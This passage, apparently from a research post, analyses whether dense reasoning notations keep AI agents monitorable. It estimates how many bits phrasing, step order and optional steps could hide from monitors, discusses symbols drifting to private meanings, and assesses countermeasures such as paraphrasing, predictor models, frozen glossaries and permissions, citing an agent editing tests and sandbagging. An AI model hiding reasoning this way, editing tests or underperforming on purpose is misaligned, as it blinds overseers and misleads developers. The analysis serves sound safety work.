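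A monitor that also sees the agent's actions would notice the change to the test in all three cases. It would still have to decide whether the change was legitimate, since sometimes the test is wrong and should be corrected. The line "fix C: slow" helps because it shows that the agent knew the fault was in the program. But the line takes about five tokens and has no effect on whether the test passes, so training that rewards short, correct answers would tend to remove it, even if the notation allows the model to state its reasons.

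### How much room there is for hidden content

One advantage of a strict notation over English is that it gives a model fewer ways to say the same thing. If a model can phrase a step in k equivalent ways, its choice among them can hide up to log₂(k) bits from an ordinary reader. With eight phrasings, that is up to 3 bits per step, or 300 bits over 100 steps, which is about as much new information as 100 tokens of book prose carried in the vector experiments. If the notation permits only one form per step, the model can't hide any information in this way.

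A model can convey information through the order of its steps and its choice of optional ones, as well as through phrasing. Five independent steps can come in 120 orders, so their order can carry log₂(120), or about 6.9 bits. Ten optional checks can carry another 10 bits. A notation could fix the order and forbid optional steps, but that would also prevent the model from rechecking a result when something looked wrong. ORION's rules against redundancy had the same drawback.

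These figures are upper limits. To use this capacity, a model would need a convention that its later passes could interpret even though the trace never explained it. OpenAI has seen no sign of this in Astra. But *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that models are getting closer to being able to do it, because a model that can make its trace follow an arbitrary instruction has part of the necessary skill.

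A dense notation would therefore reduce a risk that apparently hasn't materialised in current models, and it could increase the risk of words having private meanings. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle use tokens with meanings that people can't decode. But they argue that in practice a model learns a strong "natural language prior" from human text, so it tends to use words in their usual senses.

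A new symbol gets its meaning from a definition and the training examples the developer provides. Because it has no usual sense, reinforcement learning may change its meaning more easily than that of a common word. Familiar clipped words such as "edit" and "exp" should therefore be safer than arbitrary signs, though even ordinary words can change meaning, as o3's use of "illusions" shows.

### Checking what the symbols mean

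Andresen suggests rewriting each step in a fixed form as one safeguard. To remove hidden content, the developer has to do this while the model is reasoning. A second model restates each step, and the first continues from the restatement without seeing its own wording, so any information that was only in the phrasing is lost.

Rewriting can also expose a symbol whose meaning has shifted. The second model would use the glossary to turn "edit C" into something like "EDIT(sales program)". If the agent relies on its trace, it will then open the right file, and if it changes the test anyway, its action will visibly contradict the trace. However, the second model can't restore a reason that the agent never wrote, and its own mistakes would become part of the agent's reasoning.

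Restating the trace would also use up some of the savings. The earlier trace of 20,000 English tokens shrinks to about 6,700 at a compression ratio of 3. Restating every step in equally short notation adds another 6,700, so at the same price per token the overall ratio is only about 1.5. A cheaper second model would help. A developer could instead rewrite only a random sample of traces and compare their accuracy with that of untouched ones. A drop in accuracy would be a reason to investigate, though it could mean either that the original wording carried hidden information or that the rewriting was poor.

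The developer can also check whether a weaker model can follow each step by having it predict which file the agent will change, then comparing the prediction with what happens. If the agent changes the test instead, the prediction will be wrong. This is a better check than asking whether "-> edit C" makes sense, since the weaker model will answer yes because the glossary meaning is sensible.

The weaker model should come from a different developer if possible. A smaller model trained on the larger one's traces might learn the same private meanings and predict the agent's behaviour correctly, so no one would notice that the meanings had shifted. Andresen mentions a related idea, in which another copy of the model takes over partway through a trace. This wouldn't detect symbols whose meaning shifted during training, because the copy has the same weights.

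A model's ability to follow a trace is also weak evidence that people can. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) finds that recent models overuse constructions that people find difficult, such as turning the noun "footnote" into a verb. These constructions occur in text written for people, where clarity presumably matters more than in a reasoning trace. The paper also describes fine-tuning a model under a length penalty to test whether pressure for brevity could be a cause. A developer who wants human reviewers to understand flagged traces has to test the notation on people.

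A frozen glossary is the simplest safeguard. The developer fixes the definitions before training, and software rejects any symbol that isn't in the glossary. This prevents the model from adding symbols, but not from using an existing symbol in a new sense. No one seems to have tested how well a frozen glossary keeps meanings stable during reinforcement learning.

One way to test whether an agent uses a symbol as defined would be to replace the symbol with its full definition partway through a trace and let the agent continue. If "-> edit C" and "next, edit the program's code" lead to different actions, the agent isn't using C as defined. The test works only if the agent relies on its trace. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* measures this separately by checking how far answers depend on the written reasoning and agree with it. A codebook that decodes well can fail such a check, as Discrete Latent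 Reasoning did before reinforcement learning.

The glossary has to cover motives and doubts as well as files and numbers. Developers can't anticipate every reason an agent might have, so the notation needs to allow plain words where no symbol fits. This brings back the choice of phrasing that a strict notation was meant to remove. For monitoring, that seems an acceptable tradeoff as long as the evidence suggests that models leave things out rather than encode them.

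All these checks are safer to use as tests than as rewards, because training a model to pass them could teach it to write traces that satisfy the checker. Asking the model for a more informative trace may not work. In the results quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, prompts could make Astra harder to monitor for hacking but apparently couldn't make it easier.

### Security that doesn't depend on reading

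Mickens goes further in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (2026), arguing that security shouldn't depend on reading a model's language at all, because language can be an unreliable guide to what the model computes. This applies both to the text a model writes and to linguistic features that researchers extract from inside the network. On this view, the choice between English and a dense notation matters little for security, because neither provides a guarantee.

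For the coding agent, a developer could follow this advice by giving it permission to change the program but not the tests. The attempt to edit the test would then fail, whatever C meant. The developer could also run the finished program against a second set of tests that the agent never sees. Both measures work equally well whether the agent reasons in English, shorthand or vectors. But the restriction also prevents the agent from correcting a test that is wrong, so a person would have to approve those changes.

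OpenAI's results give Mickens's position some support. Monitors that see only actions reportedly work better on Astra than on earlier models, and OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing methods that go beyond the trace. Still, the trace has uses that permissions can't replace. It can reveal a plan before the agent acts, or show a developer that a model cheated because the task was impossible, which suggests a different remedy from blocking the cheat.

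Sandbagging is hard to catch with either approach. A model can deliberately give a wrong answer without accessing a forbidden file, and Astra can do so without leaving evidence in its trace. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests looking for inconsistent results instead. If a model solves hard problems of one kind but repeatedly fails easier ones, a developer has grounds for suspicion without reading its reasoning. To avoid suspicion, the model would have to fail in a consistent pattern across many related tests, which is harder than giving one wrong answer.
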